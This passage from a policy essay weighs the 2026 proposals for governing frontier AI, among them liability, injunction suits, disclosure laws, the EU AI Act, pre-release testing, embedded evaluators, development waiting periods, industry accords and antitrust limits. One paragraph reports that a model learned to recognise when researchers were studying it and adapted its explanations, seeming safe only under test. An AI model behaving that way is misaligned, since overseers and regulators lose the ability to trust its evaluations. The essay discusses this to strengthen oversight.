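The company still expects to come out $40 million ahead, although the expected damage is more than five times its gain. It counts all the damage from the large accident but only a fiftieth of the damage from the catastrophe, because bankruptcy would wipe out the rest of the debt. Compulsory insurance would raise *W*, but Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

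The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does moderate harm but could have done far more. If a court took the full $10 billion after the large accident, the company's expected bill would rise to $110 million, and it would wait. But a $5 billion accident would then bankrupt the company.

Liability deters rich companies more than poor ones. Anthropic, with more than $250 billion in cash, credit and new capital, could pay for most accidents short of a catastrophe. A start-up with $1 billion has much less to lose, so liability alone does the least to deter small, reckless companies. Victims also usually have to prove that a company was careless, which is hard without an agreed standard for careful AI development.

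California law bars AI developers from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that cites this law. Dario Amodei says that companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with new AI rules should not shield them from liability. He also thinks liability alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

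Some plaintiffs want courts to stop AI development rather than award damages. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They want an order barring each company from building or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. They are suing under California's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work. California's highest court accepted that kind of injury in a different case in 2023.

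Such an order would work even against a company that couldn't pay damages. But a judge would have to decide what counts as more capable, and developers outside the lawsuit could carry on. Florida has asked a court for a narrower order that would ban OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the motion is still pending. OpenAI replied that it wants rules for the entire industry, "not just one company". That is a fair objection to making policy through lawsuits against individual companies, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI itself did something wrong.

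### Disclosure in the states, stronger powers in Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish staff who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Anthropic backed both laws and SB 315, a transparency bill in Illinois, according to *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* in The Decoder.

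The fines will hardly change a large company's plans. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned in less than seven minutes at its October pace. Disclosure works mainly by informing other people. Customers can compare companies, and a victim can show a court that a company ignored its own policy. But each company writes the policy it has to follow and may later rewrite it. California's law would have allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause, as long as it published the change and gave a reason.

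The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them, test how they respond to attacks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules, and it can also order the company to restrict or withdraw a model. At Anthropic's October revenue pace, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion. That is close to the $2.8 billion cost of a six-week delay in the earlier estimate, if sales took six months to catch up, so a fine of this size could change a company's decision about whether to delay.

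A company can avoid some of these duties by keeping a model out of Europe, and it may not owe them for a model it never sells. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face might therefore have fallen outside them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws should cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. They point out that legal thresholds based on a model's features, such as the computing power used to train it, can quickly become outdated, and that the danger increasingly depends on the software around the model. US law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, because their risky products also change quickly. For AI, this approach would also cover a company's internal tests.

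### Tests with the power to stop a model

The US government already tests some models before release, but only if their developers agree. EY, the accounting firm, reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers in May 2026. On 2 June, an executive order set up a voluntary review of frontier models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that President Trump had revoked his predecessor's mandatory scheme 17 months earlier.

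Anthropic proposed a mandatory system the same month. As The Decoder describes it, independent testers would examine models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and an agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months. In November Amodei extended the idea to earlier stages. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step.

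A power to block sales changes a company's choice more directly than a fine does. If nobody may sell a model before it passes safety tests, a company gains nothing by skipping them and loses no customers to rivals that do. But this works only if the tests are reliable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 3.4% of cases on an internal benchmark, down from 18.8% for its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The model had also begun to recognise when researchers were studying it and to adapt its explanations accordingly. A regulator that relied on the improved score could therefore approve a model that had only learned to look safe during tests.

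Officials could also use licensing for political ends. A federal judge found in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and the same officials might use it to reward companies they like. Published criteria, deadlines and a right to appeal to a court would reduce that danger.

### People inside the company

Evaluators embedded in a company can see how it trains a model and whether staff follow the company's rules, while outside testers see only the finished model. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October. Such evaluators make it harder for a company to cheat secretly, so they could support any agreement on the pace of development.

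Companies choose their evaluators, negotiate what the evaluators may publish and can decline to work with them again. A law could require companies to admit evaluators, let the evaluators report directly to a regulator and bar them from working for the company for some years afterwards. Even then, someone has to act on what they find. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

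### Waiting before one model helps build the next

Amodei proposes slowing recursive self-improvement with a 60-to-90-day wait for any much more capable new model. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company needs 180 days to build its next model if it can use its latest one throughout, and that its research goes 40% faster with the latest model than with the one before. If it had to wait 90 days before using the latest model, it would do only about 64 days' worth of work in that time, and the next model would take about 206 days to build. A 14-day wait like the one Anthropic is trying would add only four days. If the latest model made research three times as fast, however, the 90-day wait would add 60 days. The rule therefore slows companies most when AI speeds up its own development most, which is when people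 have the least time to notice a problem.

The wait also makes a sudden lead less valuable, because a company can't immediately use a breakthrough to produce the next one. But a company could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable", or by labeling capability research as safety work. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a rival could buy access to the new model and use it for its own AI research during the wait.

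Amodei would go further for the most advanced models and block training or deployment beyond certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match. Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for these thresholds. Without them, nobody can tell when, if ever, the rule would stop a model. Some critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

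Congress may be more willing to act after November's elections. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 senators and about 40 representatives from outside the party. 80,000 Hours therefore expects more from measures that both parties already like, such as a duty to protect models from theft. It thinks that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports may also have enough support. These measures would help, but none would limit how fast a company could develop AI.

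### What the companies have agreed

Companies could agree on limits themselves while they wait for a law. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from their own staff that Amodei's September essay mentions, presses them to slow down. A letter can't bind an employer, but it may influence one that fears losing people it can't easily replace. That influence depends on whether the staff would leave, and many own shares that would lose value if they did.

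The companies' most formal agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor. A committee of independent directors must oversee all of this. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws" later.

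The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties of its own, but a company that publicly promised the accord's controls and secretly left them out might face a claim for deceiving its customers.

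Gan applied his race model to the accord and found that it would not slow the companies, because each can still devote as much computing power as it likes to capability research and gains as much as before from finishing early. The audits could lower the risk if they led companies to do more safety work, though by much less than a common rule on speed would. The finding about speed follows almost directly from his assumption that safety and speed are separate choices. In practice, an auditor who found a serious fault might delay a release, but the accord does not oblige the company to wait.

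### OpenAI's proposed ceilings

In September, OpenAI said it would work with other companies, "with or without government support", on a voluntary effort to set standards, including on when development should slow or stop. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity. Companies would promise not to cross a first limit until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he wants this to grow into a series of limits.

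OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which falls as models improve. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and the company expects further transformative abilities between 0.7 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%. That probability rises to 47% at 0.76 and to about 50% between 0.7 and 0.68. A small change in this measure can therefore come with a large change in what a model can do.

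The same number can't yet serve as a limit for every company. OpenAI calculated it from text in its own internal codebase, which its rivals don't have, and thezvi points out that scores also depend on how each company divides text into pieces. An independent body could write a secret test set and convert the scores to a common scale. It would also have to choose the limit carefully, because a limit just above the leader's current level would stop the leader and let others catch up, while one far above it would let the race continue for years.

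On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a flexible limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it could manage the risks of one level before moving to the next, starting with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. This resembles Amodei's thresholds, but according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI doesn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the perplexity limits. OpenAI's proposed limits don't yet bind any company, including OpenAI.

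### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Even if all the companies wanted to slow down together, US antitrust law might prevent it. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to delay better products looks like one. Amodei probably had this law in mind when he warned that some coordination would need government support.

An agreement between competitors may be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that people who thought it unsuitable for their trade should take the argument to Congress.

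There is good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. An agreement among AI companies could likewise slow safety work if they shared techniques and promised not to get ahead of one another. It could also keep prices high.

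Antitrust law usually lets companies share safety research, report incidents to one another and develop common tests, as long as these aren't a cover for fixing prices or output. Companies can also lobby together for a law. It is riskier for a company to promise publicly that it will wait 90 days if two named rivals do the same. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, after it used a call with investors to set out its terms for ending a price war with its competitor. The regulator treated the offer itself as unlawful, even though the competitor had not accepted it.

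Congress could exempt a supervised slowdown from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for carrying out voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. Using it for a slowdown would need the administration's support, which Trump has refused to give. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a private agreement on speed, though it doesn't stop any company from slowing down alone. It also gives companies that want a common pace a reason to support legislation.

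### Whether the rules would protect the public or the leaders

Safety rules can also protect the companies that ask for them from competition. OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums on models that cheaper rivals soon come close to matching. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many of these open-weight models are Chinese. Kristy Loke of King's College London finds it "very suspicious timing" that American companies called for pacing AI development as these models began to undercut them on price, though she believes the companies' safety concerns are also real. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting the companies "form a safety cartel".

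A rule can hurt a company's competitors without mentioning them. If compliance cost every developer $50 million a year, it would take 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue at its October pace and 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million. Open-weight developers would find some duties impossible to meet. In June Amodei wrote that the release of an unsafe model should be "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Anthropic could reverse a release by switching Claude off, but an open-weight developer can't recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. A law that required every developer to be able to reverse a release could therefore end open-weight development without explicitly banning it.

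The companies also help write the rules. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. UA.News also reports that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October 2026, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state ones. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to use "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back.

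Other critics expect the rules to be too weak. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warn of a federal law that would require basic disclosure and prevent states from requiring more. They compare it to Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support when many campaigners wanted to ban police from using the technology. A leading company could gain from a strict law that removed its rivals, or from a weak federal law that protected it from stricter states.

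The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, but the debate over AI rules is public and most people in it are wary of the industry. That makes capture harder, though the leaked draft shows that some of the work on those rules still happens in private.

Anthropic's proposed thresholds count against the claim that it wants to crush small competitors. Its June framework would cover only developers that use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model and also have either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. These limits also leave a gap in safety, because a rival below both financial limits would escape the rules even if its model was powerful.

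Open-weight models carry their own dangers, and a company that warns about them may be right even if it profits from doing so. Catherine Flick of the University of Staffordshire told Tom's Hardware that people already distribute versions modified to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Since motives are hard to see, the wording of a bill is better evidence than the speeches of the people who support it.

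| Design choice | What would suggest a concern for safety | What would suggest an attempt to exclude rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any company able to build the most dangerous models | Every developer, with costs that only the largest can afford |
| Open-weight models | The same danger limits for every model, tested with its safeguards removed | A ban regardless of test results |
| The leaders' own work | Limits on their next models and internal use | Exemptions for models they already have |
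| Thresholds | An independent agency sets them and publishes its reasons | Leading companies set them or supply the data in secret |
| State laws and liability | Federal law sets a minimum, and victims can still sue | Compliance protects a company from both |

Amodei's November outline does well on several of these points. It applies only to frontier companies, covers their internal work, and keeps both state laws and liability. It would restrict Anthropic's next model as well as its competitors'. But it leaves out numbers, which gives room for later lobbying, and a rule that every model must be reversible would still count against the outline. Testing all models without their safeguards would be fairer than that rule. The developer of a harmless open-weight model could then release it freely, while a company with a dangerous closed model would have to show that thieves could not steal it.

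### What a company owes after it has asked for a law

Asking for regulation doesn't fulfill a company's duty to build safely, because publishing a good proposal doesn't make the people at risk any safer. Amodei risks little by calling for a binding waiting period while a president who rejects the idea can veto it.

A company's sincere support for regulation affects how much it must do alone. If it backed a workable bill that failed, it has a stronger case that it could not get every company held to the same pace, and it may have less reason to give up its whole lead by itself. A company that calls for rules in public while its lobbyists weaken them has no such case, because it has helped create the pressure it complains about. Outsiders can check which bill a company supported, which amendments it asked for and whether it would accept a rule that burdened it more than its rivals.

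If Congress passes a law, a company's duty to build safely will continue, because regulators will learn about some dangers late, often after the company does. The law will also remove the company's best argument for taking less care, since its rivals will have to follow the same rules.
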